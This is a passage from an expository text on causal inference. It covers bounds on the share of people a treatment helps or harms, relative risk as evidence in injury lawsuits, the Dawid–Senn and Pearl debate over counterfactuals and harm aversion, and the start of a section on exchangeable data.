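If we know only the diagram and assume nothing about the functions, such as linearity or monotonicity, we can't determine how one unit's outcomes under two different inputs to the same mechanism are related. The hospital knows that 58% of the patients whom the doctors treated recover with treatment and that 40% would have recovered without it, but it can't tell how many would recover either way.

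Better data can still narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose a gambler in the casino with four machines plays the first machine, as intended, and loses. The records and the inspector's trial are consistent with any probability from 0 to 100% that this gambler would have won on the second machine. Randomising among gamblers with the same intention shows that, out of 100 who intend to play the first machine, 20 would win on it and 60 would win on the second. At most 20 of those 60 would also have won on the first, so between 40 and 60 of the 80 losers would have won on the second. The probability is therefore between 50% and 75%.

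Raghavan and Bareinboim prove the general formula for this range and show that it is as narrow as such data allow. The extra experiment helps here because there are more than two machines. With two, the win rates needed can already be calculated by subtraction from the inspector's trial and the records, so noting gamblers' intentions would not narrow the range.

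## Bounds on how many people a treatment helps or harms

For the gambler who lost on the first of four machines, the data gave only a range for the chance of having won on the second. For a treatment and an outcome that each have two values, Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the ranges for three quantities:

- The probability of necessity is P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Someone took the treatment and recovered. How likely is it that they would not have recovered without it?
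- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Someone went without the treatment and did not recover. How likely is it that they would have recovered with it?
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0). What share of people would recover with the treatment but not without it?

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of people the treatment helps. The share it harms is P(Y_1 = 0, Y_0 = 1).

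In the invented headache table, aspirin helps the 30 people in 100 who have responsive headaches, so the share helped is 0.3. A third of the 30 people who took aspirin and lost their headache would have lost it anyway, so the probability of necessity is 2/3. All 10 people who skipped aspirin and kept their headache had responsive ones, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. Everyone with a responsive headache is in one of these two groups, so weighting each probability by its group's share of the 100 people gives the share helped, 2/3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

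### What a trial allows

Let p1 be the share of people who recover when treated in a trial, and p0 the share who recover untreated. The people who recover when treated are those the treatment helps and those who recover either way. The people who recover untreated are those it harms and those who recover either way. Subtracting one from the other gives

share helped − share harmed = p1 − p0

The share harmed cannot be negative, so the share helped is at least p1 − p0. Everybody the treatment helps recovers with it and does not recover without it, so the share helped cannot exceed p1 or 1 − p0. Therefore

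max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, use an invented trial of a drug for a deadly disease, in which 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it. The share helped is then between 28% and 49%, and the share harmed between 0 and 21%. Both extremes fit the trial perfectly:

| Out of 100 patients | Fewest helped | Most helped |
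|---|---|---|
| Survive only with the drug | 28 | 49 |
| Survive only without it | 0 | 21 |
| Survive either way | 21 | 0 |
| Die either way | 51 | 30 |

The range is 21 points wide because 21% of patients survive untreated, and the drug could kill anywhere from none to all of them. If nobody survived untreated, the drug could harm nobody, and the share helped would be exactly p1.

The trial also bounds the probability of necessity for its own participants. Because the drug was assigned at random, this probability equals the share helped divided by the 49% who survive with the drug. Between 57% and 100% of the treated survivors therefore owe their survival to the drug. People who choose the drug for themselves may differ from a random participant, and based on the trial alone, their probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

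### What people's own choices add

Records of people who choose for themselves can narrow the range further. Mueller and Pearl start with an extreme case, a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Now suppose a survey finds that everyone who chooses for themselves survives, whether or not they take the drug. The 10% who would die if everyone got the drug must be people who normally avoid it and survive, so the drug kills them. The 10% who would die if nobody got the drug must be people who normally take it and survive, so the drug saves them.

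The survey helps because people's choices are related to how they would respond, perhaps through a symptom or a family history that nobody recorded. This is confounding, which usually makes an effect harder to estimate. In the two pill models, a coin toss decided who took the pill, so the records added no information to the trial results.

The method works for any numbers. Subtracting the records from the trial's results, as with the effect of treatment on the treated, shows how often the people who took the treatment would recover without it, and how often those who avoided it would recover with it. We then apply the trial bounds to takers and avoiders separately and add the results, which gives Tian and Pearl's bounds. The share helped is at least the largest of

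- 0
- P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)
- P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)
- P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y = 1)

and at most the smallest of

- P(Y_1 = 1)
- P(Y_0 = 0)
- P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0)
- P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1)

Tian and Pearl found these bounds with a computer program that searched over every possible mix of response patterns and choices, so nobody can tighten them without further data or assumptions.

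In Mueller and Pearl's main example, the trial gives the same results for women and men. With the drug, 489 of 1,000 women and 490 of 1,000 men survive. Without it, 210 of 1,000 survive in both groups. The drug goes on sale, and 70% of women and 70% of men choose to take it. A survey then finds the following:

| Out of 1,000 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug and survive | 189 | 490 |
| Take the drug and die | 511 | 210 |
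| Avoid the drug and survive | 210 | 210 |
| Avoid the drug and die | 90 | 90 |

If no man took the drug, 210 would survive. The avoiders who survive already make up all 210, so no taker would survive without the drug, and it saves the 490 takers who do survive. If every man took the drug, 490 would survive. The takers who survive already make up all 490, so no avoider would survive with the drug, and it would kill the 210 avoiders who survive without it. The drug therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

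For women, the same reasoning shows that the drug saves the 189 takers who survive. If every woman took it, 489 would survive. Only 189 of them are takers, so all 300 avoiders must be among the survivors. The drug would therefore save the 90 avoiders who now die and kill none of the others. Overall, it helps 27.9% of women and harms none.

In this example, 70% of men survive when they decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and no other way of choosing who takes it would save more. Only 49% would survive if they all took it. Mueller and Pearl point out that if doctors found a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, they could withhold the drug from those men and reach the same 70%.

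Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers so that each range would shrink to a single value. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, keep the trial results of 49% and 21% but use less convenient records. Out of 100 people, 28 take the treatment and recover, 42 take it and do not, 14 avoid it and recover, and 16 avoid it and do not. Of the 70 takers, 28 recover with the treatment and 7 would recover without it, so it helps between 21 and 28 of them. Of the 30 avoiders, 21 would recover with it and 14 recover without it, so it would help between 7 and 16. Overall, the treatment helps between 28% and 44% of people and harms between 0 and 16%. Adding the records to the trial results lowers each upper limit by only 5 points. The ranges shrink to single values only if takers and avoiders each have a recovery rate of 0 or 100%, either with the treatment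 or without it. Watson and Beckers quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

The calculation also assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that people respond to a treatment in the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical researchers rarely rely on this assumption. Taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect the outcome, and trials recruit people by strict health criteria. Researchers can sometimes detect a violation from the data. If 49% of all men take the drug by choice and survive, then at least 49% must survive when every man gets it. The trial found exactly 49%, but a result of 48% would have contradicted the assumption.

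### When the treatment harms no one

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment harms no one, the share helped is exactly p1 − p0, which is 28% in the trial. If we also have records of people's own choices, Tian and Pearl show that the other two quantities have single values too:

probability of necessity = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = (P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y = 1)) / P(X = 0, Y = 0)

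The records also provide a test. If the treatment harms no one, then everybody who recovers after choosing for themselves would also recover if everyone got the treatment, and everybody who would recover if no one got it also recovers after choosing. So monotonicity requires

P(Y_1 = 1) ≥ P(Y = 1) ≥ P(Y_0 = 1)

The men fail this test because 70% of them survive when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug, but only 49% would survive if all of them took it. The drug must therefore harm some men, although nothing in the trial suggested this.

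Passing the test does not show that a treatment is harmless. In Watson and Beckers's example, 42% of people recover when they choose for themselves. This passes because it is between 21% and 49%, yet the treatment may harm up to 16% of people. Tian and Pearl prove that any data that pass could have come from a model in which the treatment harms no one. Usually, the data could also have come from a model in which it harms some people. The women's data are an exception and rule out harm, because no woman who took the drug would have survived without it and every woman who avoided it would have survived with it.

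Watson and Beckers also question whether monotonicity is the right assumption. In a structural causal model, the background factors fix each person's outcome, but some outcomes may depend partly on chance even when every background factor is the same. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a drug, and the two outcomes are independent. Then there is a 25% chance that the person would recover without the drug but not with it, even though the drug doesn't change their chance of recovery. Monotonicity rules out such cases as well as those in which the drug causes harm.

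Watson and Beckers suggest assuming only that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. This assumption can be tested in the same way as monotonicity, but it gives a range for the share of people helped or harmed instead of an exact figure. In their example, the treatment helps between 28% and 39.5% of people under this assumption and harms at most 11.5%, some of them only by chance.

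### Did this drug cause this injury?

In a lawsuit over an injury, Y = 1 stands for the injury. The probability of necessity is then the probability that the person would not have been injured without the drug. Civil courts often ask whether the drug more likely than not caused the injury, that is, whether this probability is above 50%.

Judges and expert witnesses have tried to answer with the relative risk, the rate of injury among people exposed to the drug divided by the rate among people who are not. If there is no confounding, dividing the trial bounds by the exposed rate gives

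probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1 / relative risk

At a relative risk of 2, the right-hand side is 50%. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, quotes a 1982 ruling on people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above two meant "a greater than 50% chance" that the vaccine had caused a given case. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, gave the same threshold in 1994. In a 2004 case about breast implants, which Schachtman Law also quotes, a federal court reasoned that at a relative risk of 2, the product accounts for as many cases as all other causes together.

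If there is no confounding and the relative risk is above 2, the exposure has a more than 50% probability of having caused the injury in an exposed person picked at random from those with the injury. But a relative risk below 2 does not guarantee a probability below 50%. Suppose 30 of 1,000 exposed people become ill, compared with 20 of 1,000 unexposed people. The relative risk is 1.5, and the exposure caused at least 10 of the 30 cases. It could have caused all 30 if it also protected the 20 people who would have become ill without it. The probability is therefore between 33% and 100%.

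Watson and Beckers credit the lower bound to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who published it in 1989. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), Greenland complained that expert witnesses were still treating the excess share of cases, 1 − 1 / relative risk, as the probability of causation, and that this error had entered legal precedents and legislation.

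The excess share can be too low even if the exposure protects nobody. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count an exposure as a cause if the injury would otherwise have happened later, but a yes-or-no outcome does not record when the injury happened. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins, where one twin in each pair is exposed. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies early and the unexposed twin dies later, but still before the study ends. In the second pair, both twins survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people die, so the relative risk over the whole study is 1, and the formula gives a lower bound of zero. But the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group, so by the courts' definition it caused 100% of the deaths in that group.

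Courts outside the United States have faced the same issue. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, argues that a relative risk above 2 is enough if the claimant is typical of the group studied, and that one below 2 is inconclusive by itself. The UK Supreme Court discussed a doubling test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a toxic exposure case. Laleng and Feeny (2021) explain in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* that people still refer to the test because the discussion was not part of the ruling and the judges disagreed.

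Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit in which the relative risk is badly misleading. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. The relative risk is 1.14, and the excess is only 12.5% of the deaths with the drug. Among people who decide for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of those who take it die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who don't.

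The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would die if none of them took the drug. The 28 avoiders who died account for all of these deaths, so no taker would have died without the drug. The drug must therefore have killed both takers who died, so the probability that it killed Mr. A is 100%. Tian and Pearl's explanation is that terminally ill patients avoid the drug.

This conclusion is very sensitive to the numbers. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, then 30 of the 2,000 people would die with nobody taking the drug, and 2 of them would be takers. Those 2 might or might not be the same takers who died with the drug, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. When the injury is rare, a court would need very large and well-matched studies to rely on such a calculation.

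Mr. B, in the same example, has avoided the drug and survived, and wants to know his risk of dying if he starts taking it. Of every 2,000 people, 972 have likewise avoided the drug and survived. If everybody took the drug, 32 people would die, 2 of them takers and 30 avoiders. At most 28 of those 30 would have died without the drug too, so it would kill between 2 and 30 of the 972. Mr. B's risk is therefore between 0.2% and 3.1%. It could be almost twice the trial's 1.6% death rate on the drug because Mr. B is not a random participant. If the drug never prevents a death, his risk is 0.2%.

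### Choosing data that narrow the range

Researchers who cannot run every experiment need to know which ones would narrow a range the most. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, rank experiments by how wide the range could still be after the worst possible result, so researchers can choose before they have any results.

In one of their examples, the researchers start with only records. Of every 100 people, 20 take a treatment and recover, 10 take it and do not recover, 30 avoid it and recover, and 40 avoid it and do not recover. The treatment can help only takers who recovered and avoiders who did not, so it helps between 0 and 60% of people. The researchers then consider giving the treatment to a random sample. The records imply that between 20% and 90% of the sample would recover. If only 20% did, the treatment could help at most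 20% of people. If 55% did, it could help anywhere from 5% to 55%, which is the widest range any result would leave. The range would also be at most 50 percentage points wide if a random sample went without the treatment instead.

| Data or assumption added to the records | Widest range that could remain |
|---|---|
| None | 60 points |
| A treated sample | 50 points |
| An untreated sample | 50 points |
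| Both samples | 40 points |
| Monotonicity only | 60 points |
| Both samples and monotonicity | 0 |

The last two rows follow from Tian and Pearl's results. Monotonicity does not narrow the bounds on the share helped when we have only records, but with both samples it determines the share exactly. So researchers can't find the best combination of information by ranking each piece separately. Maringgele and Etesami treat both assumptions and experiments as candidates, each with a cost, and prove that finding the best combination within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

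The number of candidate experiments also grows fast with the number of variables. An experiment can set a yes-or-no variable to either value, measure it or ignore it, so a diagram with seven such variables has 4^7 = 16,384 candidates. Maringgele and Etesami give two tests that use only the diagram to find experiments that cannot guarantee narrower bounds. On random diagrams and 11 standard networks, the tests ruled out 50% to 88% of the candidates on average.

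Traits recorded before treatment can also narrow the range. Suppose the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21% includes two groups of equal size. In one, 98% survive with the drug and 42% without it, and in the other, nobody survives with or without it. The drug helps between 56% and 58% of the first group and nobody in the second, so it helps between 28% and 29% of all patients. Without the split, the upper limit was 49%.

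However, every group must be large enough to give reliable rates. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no traits and five million people in each of two datasets. Only 529 of the 32,768 combinations of traits appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja therefore uses a program to sort people into a few groups, keeping together those with similar patterns of choice and outcome. The data come from a design that randomly assigns some people to treatment or no treatment and lets the others choose. This provides trial data and records of people who chose for themselves from one population, but the method still requires that people respond to a treatment in the same way whether or not they chose it. In simulations with 1,500 people, a few such groups narrowed the bounds 80% to 85% as much as using all the traits could have.

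## Whether decisions about one person need counterfactuals

Bounds on the share of people a treatment helps assume that each patient has a definite outcome with the treatment and a definite outcome without it, even though we only ever see one of them. The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this assumption in 2000. If he is right, the family's question about their relative may have no answer, and doctors need a way to choose treatments without answering it.

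### Is there a fact to find?

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, point out that, except in unusual cases, a trial cannot show how often the outcomes under two treatments go together in the same patient, however large the trial is. They also doubt that this frequency describes anything real. In their view, a patient can be said to already have an outcome for each treatment only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics fix the whole future. Even then, a list of outcomes drawn up before treatment would have to allow for later conditions, such as an infection caught on the ward.

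Pearl accepts determinism as a modelling assumption. Tian and Pearl include physiology, medical history, state of mind, and the time and manner of exposure in the background variables U, and they attribute the randomness in the data to our ignorance of these details. On this view, the share of people a drug helps is a definite number even though nobody can count them, like the number of people with blood group B in the year 1200. Data can also rule out some values of this share. For example, a trial and a survey together showed that a drug with no average effect must save some people and kill others.

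Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can have definite probabilities, but agrees with Dawid that we cannot assume determinism in every model. The argument works even if the world is deterministic. Suppose a cause, described in as much detail as possible, has three states, red, green and blue, and each leads to a different outcome. A researcher's model records only whether the state is red, so when it isn't, the model gives only probabilities for the other two outcomes. To make the model deterministic, we would have to add a factor that separates green from blue. In a structural causal model, every background factor must be able to take each of its values whatever the others are, so the new factor would also split red into two states, although red has no finer division. We could still write this factor down as a mathematical device,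 but it wouldn't be a feature of the world.

A defender of Pearl can answer that the researcher chose a bad variable and should have recorded the colour. Beckers replies that nobody has a rule that separates good variables from bad ones without assuming the conclusion.

### Would or would not

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about conditional excluded middle, the principle that either B would have happened if A had happened, or B would not have happened if A had happened. For example, either the patient would have recovered without the treatment, or would not have recovered without it. The principle holds in every structural causal model because the function for Y gives exactly one value for each combination of u and x.

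Robert Stalnaker adopted the principle that an outcome either would or would not occur under a given condition in 1968, and David Lewis rejected it in 1973. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin 2024) sets out Lewis's argument. Suppose a treated patient would have an 80% chance of recovery, and that this is real chance and not a gap in our knowledge. Then the patient could fail to recover if treated, so it is false that the patient would recover. But the patient could also recover, so it is false that the patient would not. Stalnaker answered in 1981 that "would or would not" can be true as a whole even if nothing settles which half is true. Lin points out that Dawid's objection to potential outcomes closely resembles Lewis's objection to Stalnaker.

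Lin then argues for the principle from the success of potential outcomes in medicine and economics. For example, a researcher might offer a treatment to a random half of a group, and only some of that half take it. Dividing the offer's effect on recovery by its effect on uptake gives the average effect of the treatment among "compliers", the people who would take it if offered it and not otherwise. This assumes that the offer affects recovery only through uptake and that nobody would do the opposite of what the offer encourages. The usual proof sorts everybody into compliers, people who would always take the treatment, people who never would, and people who would do the opposite. If there is no fact about whether someone would accept an offer, that person belongs to none of these groups and the proof fails.

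However, Lin then shows that the method does not need the principle. In the usual theory, each "what if" question about a person has a fixed answer, such as whether they would recover with the treatment. Lin replaces each fixed answer with a probability, so a person has a chance of recovering with the treatment and a chance of recovering without it, and the individual effect is the difference between the two.

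Suppose the offer raises the chance of uptake by 80 percentage points for half the people and by 20 points for the other half. The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 points in the first half and by 70 in the second. On average, the offer then raises uptake by 50 points and recovery by 15, and dividing gives an effect of 30 points. This is the average of the individual effects, weighted by how much the offer changes each person's chance of uptake. The researcher calculates the same ratio as before, but it no longer describes a separate group of compliers.

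### When outcomes are a matter of chance

The share of people a treatment helps is harder to determine than the average effect. A person has a chance of recovery with the treatment and a chance without it, but these two probabilities don't determine how likely the person is to recover with the treatment and not without it. Beckers proposes that if a model includes every real cause of the outcome, the outcomes with and without treatment are independent given those causes, because nothing else could link them.

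This changes the answer for a single case. Suppose half of all patients are robust and have a 90% chance of recovery, half are frail and have a 10% chance, and a pill makes no difference to either chance. Half the patients then recover with or without the pill, as in the two pill models that agreed on every experiment. A patient took the pill and did not recover. This patient is frail with probability 0.9, so the probability of recovery without the pill is

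0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The earlier models gave answers of 0 and 1. Here the actual outcome matters only as evidence of frailty. If we already knew that the patient was frail, the answer would be 0.1, the ordinary interventional probability for frail patients.

Researchers rarely know every cause of a patient's recovery, so Beckers's proposal applies more easily to systems that people have built, such as computer programs. In the framework of *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026), the actual world and the imagined one can share everything except the intervention, as in Pearl's models, or nothing, or anything in between.

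### Two rules for choosing a treatment

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. Dawid and Senn would choose the action with the higher chance of recovery among patients with the same known characteristics. Here the chances are equal, so they would be indifferent.

Mueller and Pearl hold that the choice should weigh the probability of benefit against the probability of harm. Their rule is to treat if

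share helped − share harmed − λ × share harmed

is positive, where λ expresses how averse the chooser is to causing harm. As *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out, Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case λ = 0, because the share helped minus the share harmed is the average effect. With λ = 1, harming one person is as bad as failing to help two.

| What the drug might do | Helped | Harmed | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1 |
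|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave everyone with a 50% chance, with independent outcomes | 25% | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Help half and harm half | 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |

All three rows are consistent with the trial results. Someone who cares only about recovery is indifferent between taking and declining the drug in every row. Someone who thinks harming a person is worse than failing to help would decline it in the last two rows. We can't tell from the trial which row is true, but since declining is never the worse choice for someone with this second view, they should decline.

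Mueller and Pearl's best argument concerns a drug that relieves pain, where the death rate is 10% with or without the drug. The average effect on survival is zero, but the drug could either have no effect on anyone's survival or save 10% of people and kill another 10%. In the first case, everybody would want it. In the second, Mueller and Pearl expect it to scare away people who don't urgently need pain relief, while some people with unbearable suffering would take the risk.

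By Dawid and Senn's rule, it should make no difference whether the drug has no effect on who dies or causes as many deaths as it prevents. Either way, a patient's risk of death is 10% with or without the drug, so the pain relief makes taking it the better choice. Refusing makes sense only to someone who minds a death the drug causes more than a death it fails to prevent.

Dawid and Senn's strongest argument is that harm aversion can reduce the number of recoveries. If 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, treating everyone leads to 49 recoveries per 100, and no other rule that uses the same information does better. Suppose the drug harms 21% and the chooser has λ = 2. The score is 0.28 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the chooser withholds the drug and 28 fewer people per 100 recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to call this ethical. A supporter of harm aversion can reply that 28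 is a net figure, and that treating everyone would harm 21 people who would have recovered without the drug. But nobody knows beforehand who those people are, and each patient who cares only about recovering would want the drug.

Mueller and Pearl also rely on their example of men and women with the same trial results, in which the drug harms 21% of the men and none of the women. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, show how someone who looks only at outcomes can use the same survey data. The treatment a patient would choose is a characteristic of that patient, like age. The trial and the survey together showed that the drug saves only men who would choose it and kills only men who would avoid it. So men who would choose the drug should get it and men who would avoid it should not, and nobody needs to estimate the share harmed. Women do better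 with the drug whether they would choose it or avoid it.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the survey raises the minimum share of people harmed above what the trial implies if and only if the drug's average effect is positive in one of these groups and negative in the other. Their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two kinds of analysis will always agree about whether there is harm.

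This agreement does not cover how much possible harm a chooser should tolerate. In Watson and Beckers's example, treatment raises recovery from 21% to 49% and harms between 0 and 16% of people. With λ = 2, the score is between −0.04 and 0.28, so the rule does not determine whether to treat. If we assume that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, it harms at most 11.5% of people, the score is at least 0.05, and the rule recommends treatment. Dawid and Senn's rule recommends treatment without that assumption.

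The share harmed can matter when deciding whether to look for a marker like the one Mueller and Pearl suggest for the men. If the drug in the table helps half and harms half, a perfect marker would let doctors raise recovery from 50% to 100%, but if the drug does nothing, no marker would help. This argument depends on outcomes not being a matter of chance. In the middle row, the drug "helps" a quarter of patients, but no test done beforehand could identify them.

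### What counts as harm

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish two definitions of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm if the patient's outcome is worse than it would have been without the treatment. It does interventionist harm if the patient's expected outcome, given what is known about them, is worse with the treatment than without it. A drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half does counterfactual harm to those it harms, but it does no interventionist harm if nothing known in advance tells the two groups apart.

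Sarvet and Stensrud point out that medical ethics judges doctors by a standard of due care when outcomes are uncertain, although "First, do no harm" sounds like the counterfactual definition of harm. A doctor can meet this standard by prescribing a treatment that trials have found to be as good as the usual one, even if some patients do worse on it than they would have otherwise. They also object that patients never learn whether a treatment harmed them in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can check afterwards how well a policy avoided such harm.

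They read American malpractice law in a similar way. Doctors are liable if a patient would not have died "but for" their actions. If courts require certainty about this, they need to know only that the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to survive without it, and each of these facts concerns one treatment at a time. This does not cover lawsuits in which a court asks whether a drug more likely than not caused an injury. Answering that question about a past case requires the joint distribution, even if choosing a treatment does not.

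Counterfactual harm causes a further problem when there are more than two treatments. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) considers three hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis and ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome (rank) | Better outcome (rank) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
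| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 are well again after side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3) | 1/6 are well again without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the doctor would switch back to no treatment. Comparing average ranks cannot produce such a cycle.

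Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the circle comes from redefining harm for each pair of treatments. We can instead score each option once, using a patient's outcomes under all three. Each option then has one expected score, so the ranking cannot form a circle. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they are defined over complete sets of potential outcomes and not just what actually happens. Under this approach, the ranking of two treatments can depend on which other treatments we include.

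They also argue that people care about what might have been. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so no ordinary utility for money explains both preferences. A utility that includes regret does, although this does not show that people ought to choose that way.

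### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test harm aversion on a case in which the right choice is obvious. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6, but may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a life that the switch saves counts as +0.5 and a life that it takes counts as −1. If the results of the two guns are independent, the old gun would kill the player and the new one would not with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The reverse has probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The expected value of switching is

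0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so the harm-averse player keeps the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the assumption that each player has a fixed outcome for each gun. They propose calculating the chance of survival with each gun before treating gains and losses differently. Switching raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42. Half of that gain, 1/84, is still positive, so the player switches.

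Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as before, but some people whom the old antidote would have saved would die if given the new one. They think harm aversion can make sense here, because the outcomes depend on lasting differences between people rather than on the spin of a cylinder.

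Koch and colleagues answer that harm aversion can give a reasonable result even with the roulette numbers. Suppose 5/6 of arrested people would avoid rearrest before trial if a judge released them, and 6/7 would if the judge set cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes a rearrest in 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might choose release.

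They also object that there is more than one way to apply a harm-averse utility to chances. Let p0 and p1 be the chances of survival with the old gun and the new one. We could use

0.5 × (1 − p0) × p1 − p0 × (1 − p1)

This agrees with Gelman and Mikhaeil's formula whenever both chances are 0 or 1, but for the two guns it gives −1/21 again. If everyone has the same chances, Gelman and Mikhaeil's formula always favours the option with the higher chance of survival, as Dawid and Senn's rule does, so harm aversion changes which option it favours only when people's chances differ.

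### Losses that data can evaluate

A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. An ordinary loss depends on the decision and its outcome, and a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the alternatives. Koch and Imai (2026) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that researchers can use a trial or properly adjusted records to compare policies by their average counterfactual loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome.

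A penalty for harm is not additive. It applies when Y_0 = 1 and Y_1 = 0, so it contains the product Y_0 × (1 − Y_1), and its average depends on the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1. But a penalty for treating someone who would have recovered anyway depends only on Y_0. In the trial with 50% recovery, it applies to half of the people treated, whichever row of the table is true. Koch and Imai also show that every counterfactual loss is additive for a binary outcome under monotonicity.

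With only two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss. Suppose the loss is a(outcome of the chosen option) + b(outcome of the other option). Subtracting b(Y_0) + b(Y_1) doesn't change the ranking, because that sum is the same whichever option we choose. This leaves a − b, applied to the outcome of the chosen option alone.

With three options, this no longer works in general. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release people before trial, supervise them or detain them, and who regrets a harsh decision if a more lenient one would have been enough. Let us add some invented numbers. A crime costs 20, supervision costs 1 and detention costs 4. For anyone who would have committed no crime if released, the judge adds a further 1 for supervision or 4 for detention. Supervision prevents crime in 80% of cases, and detention always does. These are the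 average losses for two groups of people:

| Share who would commit no crime if released | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 16.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The judge should supervise the first group and detain the second. Under an ordinary loss that is the same for both groups, supervision could not be better for one group and detention better for the other, because the groups do not differ in their outcomes under supervision or under detention. The judge's choice depends on what would have happened after release, but the judge only needs to know how often each group commits crimes under each decision.

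## Units that share an unknown mechanism

We can learn about one patient from another even when neither affects the other, if they share an unmeasured cause such as a skilled surgeon or a bad batch of a drug. Their records are then not independent, although the causal diagram has no arrow from one patient to the other.

Suppose a clinic starts offering a treatment. Every treated patient there has the same chance of recovery, written ψ (psi). Before any results come in, ψ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first treated patient recovers with probability 1/2, the average of ψ, and so does the second. But the probability that both recover is the average of ψ², which is 1/3, whereas two independent patients would both recover with probability 1/4. If the first patient recovers, the chance for the second is therefore

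(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

The first recovery does nothing for the second patient's health. It is evidence that the clinic's ψ is high.

### Exchangeable data and de Finetti's theorem

The order of the patients makes no difference in this example. The first recovers and the second does not with probability 1/6, and the reverse has the same probability. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the units leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the clinic's patients are exchangeable without being independent. (Epidemiologists also use the word for something else, namely that the treated and untreated groups would have had the same outcomes under the same treatment.)

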